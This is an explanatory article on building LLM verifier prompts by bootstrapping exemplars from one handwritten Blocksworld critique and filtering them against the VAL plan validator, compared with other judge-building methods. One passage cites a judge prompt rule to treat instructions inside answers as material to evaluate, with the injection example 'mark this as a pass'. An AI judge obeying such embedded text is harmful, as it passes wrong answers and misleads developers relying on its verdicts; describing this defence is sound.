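# Bootstrapping Verifier Prompts from One Handwritten Example and Checking Them with an External Validator

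## What is a verifier prompt, and what can check it?

A verifier prompt instructs a large language model to judge whether an answer is correct. The answer may be a plan, a computer program, a proof or a reply to a medical question, and it may come from a person, another model or the same model. The model given this prompt is called the verifier. Its written reasoning about the answer is called a critique, which ends in a verdict such as "correct" or "wrong". Many verifier prompts include worked judgments for the model to imitate. In bootstrapping, a person writes only one of these judgments, the model generates more in the same style, and a separate program that can check the answers discards the ones whose verdicts are wrong.

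Researchers call the general practice "LLM (large language model)-as-a-judge". *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines it broadly, allowing the judge to output a score, label, ranking, preference or written explanation. A verifier is the narrow case where the output that counts is a label.

Developers use judges to score models on questions that have no answer key. They also use them in best-of-N selection, where a model writes N answers to one question and the judge picks the best, and to provide rewards in training. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compute the reward. The judge checks an answer against a list of criteria, one at a time, and marks each true or false. The reward is the total weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total positive weight on the list. If the list has two criteria, with weights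 3 and 1, an answer that meets only the first earns 0.75. Training then makes high-reward answers more likely, even if the judge was wrong about them.

### Blocksworld

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried bootstrapping on Blocksworld, an old test problem in AI planning, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). Blocks sit on a table, alone or in towers, and a single hand moves one block at a time. A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it. There are four actions, each with preconditions, which must be true before the hand can act, and effects, which describe how the arrangement changes.

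| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up x | x is clear and on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds x |
| Put down x | The hand holds x | x is on the table and clear; the hand is empty |
| Stack x on y | The hand holds x; y is clear | x is on y and clear; y is no longer clear; the hand is empty |
| Unstack x from y | x is on y and clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds x; y is clear |

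Planning researchers write such puzzles in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) divides a PDDL specification into three components. The domain defines the actions and the vocabulary for describing the world, and it stays the same from problem to problem. The initial state lists what is true at the start, and the goal lists what must be true at the end. The precondition for picking up a block, for example, is `(and (clear ?ob) (ontable ?ob) (handempty))`, where `?ob` stands for any block. A plan is a sequence of actions. It is correct if every action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the final state satisfies the goal.

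One of Bohnet and colleagues' sample problems shows why both halves of that definition matter. Block b4 is on the table with b1, b2 and b5 stacked on it in that order, and b3 stands by itself. The goal is to have b3 on b2, b2 on b5, and b1 on b4. The model proposed eight actions. The first six were to unstack b5 and put it down, unstack b2 and stack it on b5, then pick up b3 and stack it on b2. These six actions achieve the goal, since b1 never left b4. The last two were to pick up b1 and stack it on b4, but the hand can pick up only blocks that are on the table. Step seven is therefore impossible and the plan is wrong, though it would have been correct if it had stopped after step six. When the model critiqued its own plan, it went through the actions in order, found the broken precondition at step seven and judged the plan wrong.

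### The parts of a verifier prompt

Bohnet and colleagues assembled the fullest version of their verifier prompt from these parts, in this order:

- the rules of the task, here the PDDL domain with its actions, preconditions and effects;
- worked judgments for the model to imitate;
- checking instructions, which have the model look up each action's preconditions, verify that they hold, then apply the action and write out the resulting state;
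- the problem and the proposed plan;
- the required form of the verdict, which must be one of three phrases: "the plan is correct", "the plan is wrong" or "goal not reached".

The last phrase covers a plan that runs to the end but leaves the blocks in the wrong places. Fixed wording also lets a few lines of code extract the verdict and compare it with another program's.

The researchers also measured what some of these parts contribute. In their set-up, the model writes a plan, judges it, and tries again if it judges the plan wrong, for up to ten rounds. On 1,000 Blocksworld problems with three to seven blocks, about 56% of the first plans were correct. With everything in the prompt except the worked judgments, 79.5% of the final plans were correct. Removing the rules of the domain lowered this to 74.4%, and removing the numbered checks as well lowered it to 64.0%. When the researchers also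 replaced the instruction to verify each action with a general request to reason step by step, the figure fell to 57.5%, hardly better than with no judging. Spelling out how to check therefore produced most of the benefit in this test. The models dated from October 2024, and newer ones may need less direction.

Prompts for other tasks have a similar structure. The verifier prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026), which is for judging an answer against a single criterion, has a role, a list of inputs, a set of requirements and an output format. One requirement is to treat any instructions inside the answer as material to evaluate, which guards against answers containing text like "mark this as a pass". The output is a short reason followed by PASS or FAIL.

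The evidence for putting the reason first is mixed. Zhang and colleagues compared both orders on medical and scientific questions, and in five of eight settings verdicts were most accurate when they came before the critique. They suggest that when a weak judge writes the critique first, the critique can lead it to a wrong verdict. Checking a plan is probably different, since nobody can tell whether step seven is possible without working out what the first six steps did.

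The worked judgments are exemplars. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024) defines an exemplar as an example of a completed task that a prompt shows to a model. Prompting without exemplars is zero-shot, with one is one-shot, and with a handful is few-shot. Adding exemplars changes the prompt but not the model's parameters. For a judge, an exemplar has to contain a judgment as well as an answer. Those in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) consist of a question, the true answer, a generated answer and a yes-or-no verdict, and the experiments use none, one or four of them. The Blocksworld exemplars have no answer key, so each needs a full critique that walks through the plan. The few-shot prompt for Blocksworld contains eight exemplars.

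A capable model may not gain anything from exemplars. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that for recent strong models, exemplars mostly help with formatting the output, and that zero-shot prompting was most accurate in most settings. Those experiments tested problem solving, though, and the findings may not apply to judging someone else's solution.

### External validators

An external validator is a program, separate from the language model, that decides whether an answer is correct. The usual validator for PDDL plans is VAL, which Howey, Long and Fox (2004) first built for an international planning competition whose entrants produced several thousand plans. VAL starts from the initial state, checks each action's preconditions, applies its effects, and compares the final state with the goal. The checking instructions in the Blocksworld prompt have the model follow the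 same steps in writing.

Unit tests are small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses them in the standard way for a set of programming problems, counting a generated program as correct if it passes every test that comes with the problem.

In mathematics the validator is a proof checker, which accepts a theorem only if each step of its proof follows from the rules of a formal logic. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) explains why one such checker, Isabelle, can be trusted. A small core program, the kernel, implements the rules of the logic, and every theorem must pass through it. The many tools around the kernel can contain bugs, but these lead only to error messages when the kernel rejects a proof.

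A validator is sound if it accepts only correct answers, and complete if it accepts every correct answer. VAL's procedure follows the definition of a correct plan, so in theory it is both, but Abdulaziz and Lammich found bugs that made the program accept some wrong plans and crash on some correct ones. A proof checker is sound by design, but it is complete only for proofs written in its own formal language, so it will reject a correct textbook proof that skips the easy steps.

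Unit tests guarantee neither property. A function that should return the larger of two numbers but always returns the second will pass a test on 2 and 5. Tests can also reject correct work. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a problem found in an audit of a coding benchmark. A task may ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests check only one location, so a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

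### The two error rates

A verifier is neither sound nor complete, so it is useful to measure how often it accepts wrong plans and how often it rejects correct ones. Suppose a verifier checks 100 plans, 40 correct and 60 wrong, and gives the following verdicts.

| | Plan is correct | Plan is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: correct | 38 | 9 (false acceptances) |
| Verdict: wrong | 2 (false rejections) | 51 |
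| Total | 40 | 60 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier judges correct, here 9 out of 60, or 15%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it judges wrong, here 2 out of 40, or 5%. A sound validator has a false acceptance rate of zero, and a complete one has a false rejection rate of zero. Many papers call these two rates the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Others, including Zhang and colleagues, report the complements, which are the shares of positive and of negative cases that the judge gets right.

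The chance that an accepted plan is wrong depends on both rates and on the share of plans that are correct. In the example, the verifier accepts 47 plans, of which 9 (about 19%) are wrong. If only 10 of the 100 plans had been correct, the same two rates would have left more than half of the accepted plans wrong. A verifier that looks reliable on easy problems, where most plans are correct, can therefore be unreliable on hard ones even if both rates stay the same.

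Overall accuracy hides even more, because a verifier that rejects nearly everything can score well when most plans are wrong. Stechly and colleagues had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 judge 500 Blocksworld plans. It accepted 64 of 345 wrong plans and rejected 24 of 155 correct ones. They repeated the test on Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with its vocabulary swapped for unrelated words. There GPT-4 accepted only 2 of 397 wrong plans but rejected 100 of 103 correct ones, and its accuracy was still 79.6%. These figures are too old to show what current models can do, but they are still a good reason to report both how often a verifier accepts wrong plans and how often it rejects correct ones.

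### Why use a model where a program can judge?

Where a trustworthy validator exists and can parse the answers, people should generally use it instead of a model. VAL, for example, can check a plan almost perfectly, and each check costs less than one by a model. Anthropic lists code-based graders as fast, cheap and reproducible, and model-based graders as more expensive and liable to give different results on different runs.

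The model saves money at an earlier stage, when someone has to turn the task into a form that a program can read. VAL needs a PDDL domain, a PDDL problem and a plan in matching notation, and most planning in ordinary life has none of these. Bohnet and colleagues, who give arranging a holiday and scheduling meetings as examples, consider it unrealistic to assume a perfect checker for most planning tasks of interest. A language model can translate the request into PDDL, but so far not reliably. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of such translations kept the meaning of the original. A validator given a bad translation checks the plan against the wrong task. The strongest reason for wanting a verifier is that it can read the request as the person wrote it.

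Explanations are a weaker reason to use a model as the verifier. A critique that names the failed step and gives the cause in plain words helps whoever has to repair the plan. Stechly and colleagues found some evidence of this on Blocksworld. GPT-4 eventually solved 60 of 100 problems when it was told only that its plan was wrong, and 87 when it was also told the first error. On their other puzzles, the extra detail made little difference. But the feedback came from VAL, which can report what is wrong with a plan and suggest repairs. A model's explanations are therefore an advantage mainly over validators that return only pass or fail, and only if the explanations are accurate.

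A system can also use a validator and a verifier at different stages. Bohnet and colleagues used VAL, a PDDL validator, to screen exemplars while building the prompt and again to score the finished plans. While the model was solving new problems, it used only its own verdicts to decide which plans to keep.

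## How is a verifier prompt bootstrapped from one example?

Bohnet and colleagues got eight exemplars from one handwritten critique by having the model critique plans for training problems and using VAL to screen the results.

Bohnet, Nova and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, generated the training problems with a short program. It takes three to seven blocks, arranges them at random into a starting position and a goal, and skips the problem if the two are the same. The program produced about 28,000 different problems, of which 25,500 became the training set.

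### The procedure

Bohnet and colleagues describe the bootstrapping in two sentences. The pseudocode below is a reconstruction that adds the steps a programmer would need.

```
INPUTS
  domain      the PDDL rules of Blocksworld
  problems    training problems
  seed        one problem, plan and critique; a person writes the critique
  model       the language model, which writes both plans and critiques
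  VAL         the external validator
  n           the number of exemplars (here 8)
OUTPUT
  a verifier prompt containing n exemplars

 1  prompt = template(domain, [seed])
 2  pool = []
 3  for each problem in problems:
 4      history = []
 5      repeat at most 11 times:
 6          plan = model writes a plan for problem, given history
 7          critique = model answers prompt, given problem and plan
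 8          accepted = critique ends with "the plan is correct"
 9          valid = VAL accepts plan for problem
10          if accepted == valid:
11              add (problem, plan, critique) to pool
12          if accepted: go to the next problem
13          add plan and critique to history
14  exemplars = choose n items from pool
15  return template(domain, exemplars)
```

Line 10 is the verdict filter. VAL's answer never reaches the model and only determines whether line 11 saves the critique. The filter compares only verdicts, so a critique with a faulty step but the correct verdict also gets through. Line 14 stands for several decisions that the researchers did not report.

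### The prompt template

The template combines the parts of the verifier prompt listed earlier and adds an instruction to verify every action. But none of the three checks (look up the preconditions, verify them, apply the action) includes comparing the final state with the goal. Only the verdict "goal not reached" implies this comparison. The seed example should probably end with it to make up for the missing instruction.

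Bohnet and colleagues don't print the seed or the eight exemplars, but they do print several critiques that the model wrote without exemplars, and a seed could take the same form. Each step has three parts, one per check. Every precondition is marked "true" or "false", usually with a note of where the fact comes from, such as the initial state or an earlier step. Some critiques list only what an action changed and add that everything else stays the same, while others repeat the whole state. The critiques of wrong plans stop at the first impossible action, although the model was prompted to assess every action. The person who writes the seed can decide these details of format.

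### A worked case

Suppose a training problem has three blocks. Block b1 is on b2, and b2 and b3 are on the table. The goal is to have b1 on b3 and b2 on b1. The model proposes four actions and critiques them as follows (abridged).

| Action | Preconditions | Resulting state |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack b1 from b2 | b1 is on b2: true. b1 is clear: true. The hand is empty: true. | The hand holds b1; b2 and b3 are on the table and clear |
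| 2. Stack b1 on b3 | The hand holds b1: true. b3 is clear: true. | b1 is on b3; b2 and b3 are on the table; b1 and b2 are clear; the hand is empty |
| 3. Pick up b2 | b2 is clear: true. b2 is on the table: true. The hand is empty: true. | The hand holds b2; b1 is on b3 and clear; b3 is on the table |
| 4. Stack b2 on b1 | The hand holds b2: true. b1 is clear: true. | b2 is on b1 and clear; b1 is on b3; b3 is on the table; the hand is empty |

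The critique finds both goal facts in the last state and ends with "the plan is correct". VAL runs the same four actions and accepts the plan. The verdicts match, so the critique goes into the pool.

Suppose the critique had left out, at step one, that lifting b1 makes b2 clear. At step three it would have listed b2 as not clear and labeled the plan incorrect. VAL would still have accepted the plan, so the filter would have dropped the critique. The table below gives the outcome for this and other cases.

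| Plan | Verdict of the critique | VAL | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four actions | The plan is correct | Accepts | Keep |
| All four actions | The plan is wrong | Accepts | Drop |
| Picking up b2 first, with b1 still on it | The plan is wrong | Rejects | Keep |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | Goal not reached | Rejects | Keep |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | The plan is correct | Rejects | Drop |
| Steps 1 to 3 only | The plan is wrong | Rejects | Keep, or drop under a stricter filter |

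The last case arises because the prompt allows three verdicts but the filter distinguishes only two. The first three actions are all possible, so "goal not reached" is the accurate verdict, but "the plan is wrong" also agrees with VAL's rejection. A stricter filter could use VAL's report of what is wrong with the plan to require the exact verdict. This would drop a few more critiques, but the exemplars would then use the three verdicts consistently.

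### The loop

When Bohnet and colleagues use the finished prompt on new problems, each round of the loop has three steps:

1. **Plan.** The model receives the domain, 16 other problems with their solutions, the new problem and the history of failed attempts. It writes a plan.
2. **Critique.** The same model receives the verifier prompt with the problem and the plan, but without the history.
3. **Revise.** If the verdict is "the plan is correct", the loop ends and returns the plan. Otherwise the plan and its critique join the history, along with a request to explain the error and fix it, and the model plans again.

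The loop allows ten revisions, so it produces at most eleven plans. If it reaches that limit, it returns the last plan, even if the verifier rejected it. It never goes back to an earlier plan, so if the verifier rejects a correct one, that plan is lost unless the model writes it again.

The earlier sample plan with the impossible seventh step came from the third round of such a run. In the first round, the model proposed twelve actions, and the ninth was to pick up b2 while b3 was on top of it. Its second plan tried to remove b3 first, but by that step b5 was on top of b3.

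For the fourth round, Bohnet and colleagues reprint the twelve-action plan from the first round, but the critique below it goes through and accepts a different plan with eight actions. Either the paper contains a misprint or the verifier checked a plan it had not been given. A few lines of code could catch such mismatches by comparing the actions in a critique with those in the plan, and this check would be worth adding to the bootstrapping as well.

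#### Voting

The researchers also tried having the model write several critiques of each plan and taking the majority verdict, a method called self-consistency. A tie counts as "wrong" and leads to another revision. With *c* critiques per plan, a loop of *s* rounds makes *s* + *cs* calls to the model, so eleven rounds take at most 22 calls with one critique and 66 with five. Most runs ended early, so the averages were far lower, at 6.3 calls per problem with one critique and 14.0 with five.

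Two critiques per plan took 12.2 calls, nearly as many as five critiques did. The rule for ties may explain this. We can illustrate it with the verifier from the earlier example, which accepts 15% of wrong plans and rejects 5% of correct ones, if we assume that its critiques err independently.

| Critiques per plan | Wrong plans accepted | Correct plans rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 9.8% |
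| 5 | 2.7% | 0.1% |

With two critiques, both have to accept a plan, so nearly a tenth of the correct plans go back for revision. Five critiques catch about as many wrong plans and almost never reject a correct one. In practice the benefit of voting will be smaller, since critiques from one model tend to share mistakes.

Voting also requires some randomness in the model's output. The temperature setting controls this randomness, and at zero the five critiques would be nearly identical. The default in these experiments was zero, and Bohnet and colleagues do not say whether they raised it for the votes.

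### What the researchers left unstated

Anyone who wants to repeat the bootstrapping has to make several decisions without guidance. Bohnet and colleagues do not report:

- how many critiques they generated and how many the filter dropped;
- how many of the eight exemplars judge a correct plan and how many a wrong one;
- how they chose the eight, and whether the seed is among them;
- what temperature they used to generate the critiques;
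- whether they generated all the critiques from the seed alone, or added early survivors to the prompt and continued from there.

### How many critiques to generate

If 89% of verdicts are right, as in the earlier example, about nine critiques will yield the eight exemplars needed. But generating a few hundred takes little work when VAL does the checking, and it gives a wider choice of exemplars.

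Developers can also use a larger batch to measure the one-exemplar prompt's false rejection and false acceptance rates, by counting the dropped critiques separately for correct and wrong plans. They can then test the eight-exemplar prompt on other problems to see whether either rate has improved. If the filter dropped almost nothing, the model could already judge these plans well, and more exemplars may not help much.

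When the filter drops a critique, a developer can move on to another plan or ask for a new critique of the same one. Asking again risks letting in critiques that are right by luck, since a verifier that guessed at random would match VAL's answer within three tries 87.5% of the time. Retrying is also unnecessary with 25,500 training problems available.

At temperature zero, a retry would mostly reproduce the same critique. A higher temperature gives more varied critiques but probably more errors. For eight exemplars, zero seems the better choice, since different problems already provide variety and a consistent format is useful. If early critiques that pass the filter are added to the prompt, later critiques may improve, but they may also copy any mistakes the filter missed.

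### The mix of verdicts

The mix of acceptances and rejections in the pool depends on which rounds the critiques come from. Just over half of the model's first plans were correct, so first-round critiques would be fairly balanced. Later rounds add mostly rejections, because a run stops as soon as the verifier accepts a plan. With one critique per plan, runs on validation problems averaged about three rounds, so they produced at least two rejections for every acceptance. Eight exemplars drawn at random from whole runs would therefore include about five or six rejections.

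A verifier may accept too many answers if most of the examples in its prompt are acceptances, but a majority of rejections may be harmless. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* tested this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which judged the same answers to questions about videos with different sets of four examples. When three of the four examples had the verdict "yes", the judge accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, while the human consensus accepted only 56.5%. It made 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections there. In a second dataset, it accepted 83%, compared with 63.5% for the humans. When three of the four verdicts were "no", its acceptance rate stayed within two percentage points of the human rate in both datasets.

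The proposed explanation is that the judge already leaned towards accepting, so "yes" exemplars strengthened this tendency and "no" exemplars only offset it. The evidence is thin because the experiment had only one set of four exemplars with mostly "yes" verdicts, and that set also had a different mix of question types. The effect may also be weaker in Blocksworld, where the verdict follows a long check rather than coming straight after the answer. Still, false acceptances were by far the Blocksworld verifier's most common error, so it makes sense to avoid a prompt full of acceptances.

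The seed also has a verdict, and at first it is the only exemplar in the prompt. In the same video experiments, sets with a single "yes" exemplar led to acceptance rates five to seven points higher than sets with a single "no". Part of this difference may have come from the answers, because the model that wrote them also saw the exemplar.

The plan in a seed also affects what the seed can demonstrate. A correct plan allows a complete check and a comparison with the goal, but has no broken precondition to show. A plan with an impossible action shows a broken precondition but is less suited to demonstrating the other two, particularly if the critique stops at that action. The filter can correct for some of this later if the pool contains all three verdicts.

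In *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence? (2026)*, models classify why one paper cites another. To cover every label, the prompt is filled by taking one exemplar per label in turn. With six labels and three exemplars, half of the labels never appear. Eight exemplars are enough to cover the three Blocksworld verdicts, and the same rule would give two verdicts three exemplars each and the third verdict two. A developer who wants as many acceptances as rejections could instead use four correct plans, two plans with an impossible action, and two that miss the goal.

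The verifier prompt should cover both kinds of failure. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues counted them for a model trained on Logistics, a planning problem about delivering packages by truck and plane. On 500 problems like those in its training, 57 plans broke a precondition and 125 missed the goal. For a model tested on harder problems than it was trained on, the figures were 180 and 237.

### Choosing the eight

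The simplest method is to choose exemplars at random. Bohnet and colleagues drew their planning exemplars at random from the training set and gave each problem the same exemplars in every experiment. They may have chosen exemplars for the critiques the same way.

Its weakness is that one draw can differ a lot from the next. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, five draws of a single exemplar gave acceptance rates from 53% to 71% on one dataset. One draw appeared to raise the score by 16 points over a prompt without exemplars, but the average gain over all five was 6 points and not statistically significant. Sets of four exemplars varied much less, with a range of about 4 points once the "yes"-heavy set was excluded. Developers can therefore learn something by comparing several sets of eight. If they keep the best set, they need fresh problems to measure it, since part of its lead will be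 luck.

Other researchers choose exemplars for coverage. *LLMs as Assessors (2026)*, which has models judge whether documents are relevant to a search query, starts with random exemplars and then tries stratified sampling, which draws from each of several groups. To build a judge that rates stories, *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models? (2026)* sets aside 20% of 97 stories as possible exemplars, uses a clustering program to group those with similar scores, and picks representative ones. It uses the other 80% to check the judge against human ratings. For Blocksworld, the groups could be based on the number of blocks, the verdict and the step at which a plan fails.

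A prompt could also use different exemplars for each new problem, chosen by similarity. *LLMs as Assessors* cites a comparison of seven selection methods on one small model, in which exemplars from the same query as the document being judged worked best. Selecting exemplars this way would be feasible in Blocksworld with thousands of training problems, but it requires a large pool of critiques and makes the verifier harder to test because the prompt keeps changing.

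Fewer than eight examples may be enough. *AltRA-Test* (2026) varied the number of examples from zero to fifteen on five datasets and found that most results changed little beyond three to five. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), where models predict the preferences of individual people, one example was significantly worse than four or eight, which did not differ significantly from each other. Neither experiment involved checking plans.

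### Difficulty, length and duplicates

A random draw from the training set will contain few of the simplest problems, those with three blocks. Three blocks can form only 13 arrangements, which makes 156 pairs of different starts and goals, less than 1% of the problems. The filter, however, favors short plans, because it removes critiques that reach a wrong verdict, and long plans offer more chances for error. If a critique handles each action correctly 98% of the time, it will check a four-action plan without a mistake 92% of the time, and a sixteen-action plan 72% of the time.

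Easy exemplars may not be a disadvantage. Bohnet, Nova and colleagues gave 70 solved problems to Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked it to plan for eight or nine blocks. It solved 36.3% of the new problems when the exemplars had three to seven blocks, and 18.4% when they had eight or nine. But these exemplars were plans rather than critiques, and a critique of a short plan cannot show how to track a state over many steps, so it seems sensible to include at least one or two long critiques.

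If the verifier imitates long critiques, however, its own become longer, and each one that rejects a plan goes into the history for the next round. The loop stops early if the planning prompt exceeds the length limit, which happened with Mini-Grid, a puzzle about moving through locked rooms, but not with Blocksworld. Listing only the changes after each action would shorten the critiques, but the model would have to look back further to find out whether a block is clear. Writing out the whole state avoids this but gives the model more chances to miscopy a fact.

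Longer prompts can also change how strict a judge is. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten models on checking 600 answers against the true ones. With detailed prompts, which had more instructions as well as more examples, the share of errors that were false acceptances fell by 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy hardly changed. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, so the shift involved few errors. Even so, developers should measure the false acceptance and false rejection rates again whenever they lengthen the prompt.

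Duplicates waste some of the eight places. Two critiques from the same run can be nearly identical. In the sample run, for example, the first two plans began with the same eight actions. Two problems can also differ only in their block names. A simple precaution is to take at most one critique from each problem and rename the blocks in a standard order before comparing problems.

A verifier's training data has more room for repetition than a prompt does. *Critique to Verify* (2025) removes identical solutions before generating critiques, but *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that training on several critiques of the same solution improved the verifier, possibly because the errors in individual critiques averaged out. In a prompt with only eight exemplars, a critique of a different plan is probably more useful than a second critique of the same plan.

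## How else can a judge be built from little human input?

Bohnet and colleagues started with one handwritten critique and a program that could check any plan. A developer who has neither may still have an answer key, a set of labeled outputs or an expert who can judge a few dozen cases. The table compares the Blocksworld procedure with methods that start from these materials.

| Method | A person supplies | The model writes | What decides which material stays |
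|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld bootstrapping | One critique and a validator | Plans and critiques | Whether the verdict matches the validator's |
| Automated bootstrapping | About ten training inputs and a scoring function | Exemplars | The scoring function |
| Showing the answer | Problems with known answers | Critiques, with a correct solution in view | Whether the verdict matches the answer key |
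| Refining guidelines | 100 labeled claims of each type | Guidelines, then exemplars | The score on validation claims |
| Expert critiques | About 30 verdicts with critiques | Critiques of the same and further cases | The expert |
| Judging programs | Labeled outputs, sometimes with rubrics | Python code | Agreement with the labels |

### Automated bootstrapping

DSPy, a software library for writing programs that call language models, includes a tool named BootstrapFewShot. The developer specifies a program's inputs and outputs, supplies training inputs and writes a metric, a function that scores each result. For a Blocksworld verifier, the inputs would be a problem and a plan, and the outputs would be a critique and a verdict. The metric could run VAL on the plan and return "true" if VAL's verdict matches the verifier's.

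According to DSPy's *BootstrapFewShot family*, the tool then works as follows:

1. It copies the program to serve as a teacher. The developer can choose a stronger model for this role.
2. It puts up to 16 labeled training examples in the teacher's prompt.
3. It runs the teacher on each training example, after removing that example from the prompt so that the teacher cannot copy the answer.
4. It applies the metric. If the result passes, the trace (the inputs and outputs of each model call) becomes an exemplar.
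5. It puts up to four of these exemplars in the finished prompt and adds labeled examples until there are 16 in total.

The last step needs care with a verifier. A labeled Blocksworld example would normally contain a problem, a plan and a verdict but no critique, so up to 12 of the 16 exemplars would show a verdict without any reasoning. A developer who wants eight full critiques can set both limits to eight, which leaves no room for examples without critiques if enough critiques pass.

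By default, each training example gets one round, or attempt. The developer can allow more, but the documentation advises against more than two or three unless the metric is very strict. The tool's guide sets the temperature to 1.0 in every round, but the DSPy reference's description of the rounds setting applies 1.0 only from the second round on. As with retries in Blocksworld, extra rounds let more critiques pass by luck.

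A variant that uses more compute builds 16 candidate prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one. One candidate has no exemplars and another has only labeled examples, so the search can reveal that bootstrapping was unnecessary. But unless the developer supplies separate validation examples, the tool scores the candidates on the training examples, which favors prompts that happen to fit them. Similarly, if the metric itself calls a language model, its unreliability will let some exemplars pass by luck.

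### Training on filtered reasoning

Keeping a model's reasoning only when it leads to the right answer is an older practice than these tools. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a model to solve problems. The researchers had ten worked solutions to multiple-choice questions about common sense, and 9,741 further questions with an answer key. GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, wrote its reasoning and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the original model on it, and repeated the process with the improved model.

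In this loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those questions, the researchers added a step they called rationalization: they marked the correct option in the prompt, asked the model for reasoning that led to it, and removed the mark before training. The final model answered 72.5% of the test questions correctly, compared with 68.8% without rationalization and 60.0% for a model trained on the answers alone.

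The researchers also tried raising the temperature to get more correct answers from the same questions. This led to more correct answers with bad reasoning, and the resulting models were worse. The result is a reason to be cautious about DSPy's temperature of 1.0, though a few odd exemplars in a prompt may do less harm than thousands in training data.

Judging makes the problem worse because there are few possible verdicts, so a guess is more likely to be correct. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly through sound reasoning and guesses the other 40. With five possible answers, 8 guesses will be correct on average, so about 12% of the reasoning that passes the filter will come from guesses. With two possible verdicts, 20 guesses will be correct on average, and the share rises to 25%. Zelikman and colleagues noted that yes-or-no decisions produce many poor rationales, and left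 open how to filter them out.

### Showing the model the answer

*Generative Verifiers* (2024) trained judges for grade-school mathematics. The paper first considered asking a model to check solutions step by step and keeping the critiques with the right verdict, but many of these critiques were poor. It therefore added to the prompt a reference solution, another solution by the same model that had reached the correct final answer, and instructions to use it to find any erroneous step. The paper filtered the critiques by verdict as before, then left the reference out of the training data so that the verifier would learn to work without one.

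They added a second filter because the program that checked final answers sometimes rejected correct ones, and some solutions reached the right number by faulty steps. They generated several critiques of each solution and used them only if more than half agreed with the program's verdict.

Verifiers trained on critiques written with a reference were significantly better than those trained on critiques written without one. In the full system, a trained verifier chose among several solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro, raising the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of that gain would have come from having several solutions to choose from, so it does not measure the effect of the reference.

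A model that sees a reference may compare final answers instead of checking the steps. Its critiques will then nearly always have the right verdict, which makes filtering them by verdict much less useful. The model can also keep doing this after training, when it no longer has a reference. In one printed example, the trained verifier correctly approved a solution about swimming times but noted that "the expected answer is also 54 minutes", though its prompt contained no expected answer. In other examples, the verifier worked out its own solution under the heading "Expected Answer" and caught real errors by comparing it with the solution being checked. But if its own solution were wrong, the same comparison could lead it to reject a correct one.

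In Blocksworld, a reference plan would be a poor hint because different plans can solve the same problem. VAL's report of where a plan fails would be more useful. A model told that step seven is impossible can explain why, but it may rush through the first six steps, and the exemplar needs to show how to track them.

If the rules are simple enough, a program can write the entire critique. *Generative Verifiers* did this for two word puzzles, including one that involved joining the last letters of a list of names. The program filled in the answers to fixed questions, such as whether "b" is the last letter of "Jacob". A small model trained on these critiques selected solutions nearly as well as a perfect verifier, even for longer lists than it had seen in training. A Blocksworld simulator could similarly print the preconditions and the state after each action. This would take some programming,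 but it would avoid the reasoning errors that a verdict filter can miss.

### Refining guidelines

In *BOOST* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2025), a model wrote guidelines and then exemplars for a fact-checking task. A model translates each claim into a short program that can retrieve documents, answer questions from them and judge smaller claims, and the program returns "true" or "false". People supplied 100 labeled claims for each of six types of claim, plus labeled claims for validation, but wrote no sample programs.

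The method takes the claims in batches of ten. GPT-4.1 reads each program, its verdict and a record of what every function returned, which can show, for example, that a search missed the relevant document. It diagnoses the errors, turns the diagnoses into general guidelines, and writes several sets of sample programs that follow them. The method then tests each set on the validation claims and replaces the current set with the best new one if that has a higher F1 score.

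F1 combines precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, with recall, the share of true claims that the judge accepts. It is high only if both are high. The version here, macro F1, also calculates the score for rejected claims and averages the two. Averaging the published results over the six types gives these figures:

| Prompt | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| No guidelines or exemplars | 71.5 |
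| Exemplars for three random claims | 71.6 |
| Exemplars revised directly, without guidelines | 71.5 |
| Refined guidelines only | 73.6 |
| Refined guidelines and selected exemplars | 76.3 |

Exemplars written without guidelines made no difference on average. These random exemplars did not have to reach the right verdict, so the result is not evidence against filtering exemplars by verdict. The guidelines added about two points and the selected exemplars nearly three more. Each type had only about 200 test claims, so some of the gain from guidelines may be chance, but the gain is consistent with the Blocksworld results, where written checking instructions produced most of the benefit.

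### Expert critiques

For many tasks, no program or answer key can define a good answer. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, a guide by Hamel Husain on hamel.dev, describes a method for these tasks called critique shadowing. The person whose judgment matters most for the product, such as a lawyer for an AI legal assistant, marks each output pass or fail and writes a critique. Husain starts with about 30 examples and continues until no new kinds of failure appear. Some of the critiques go into the LLM judge's prompt as examples. The developer then compares the judge's verdicts with the expert's, revises the prompt and repeats.

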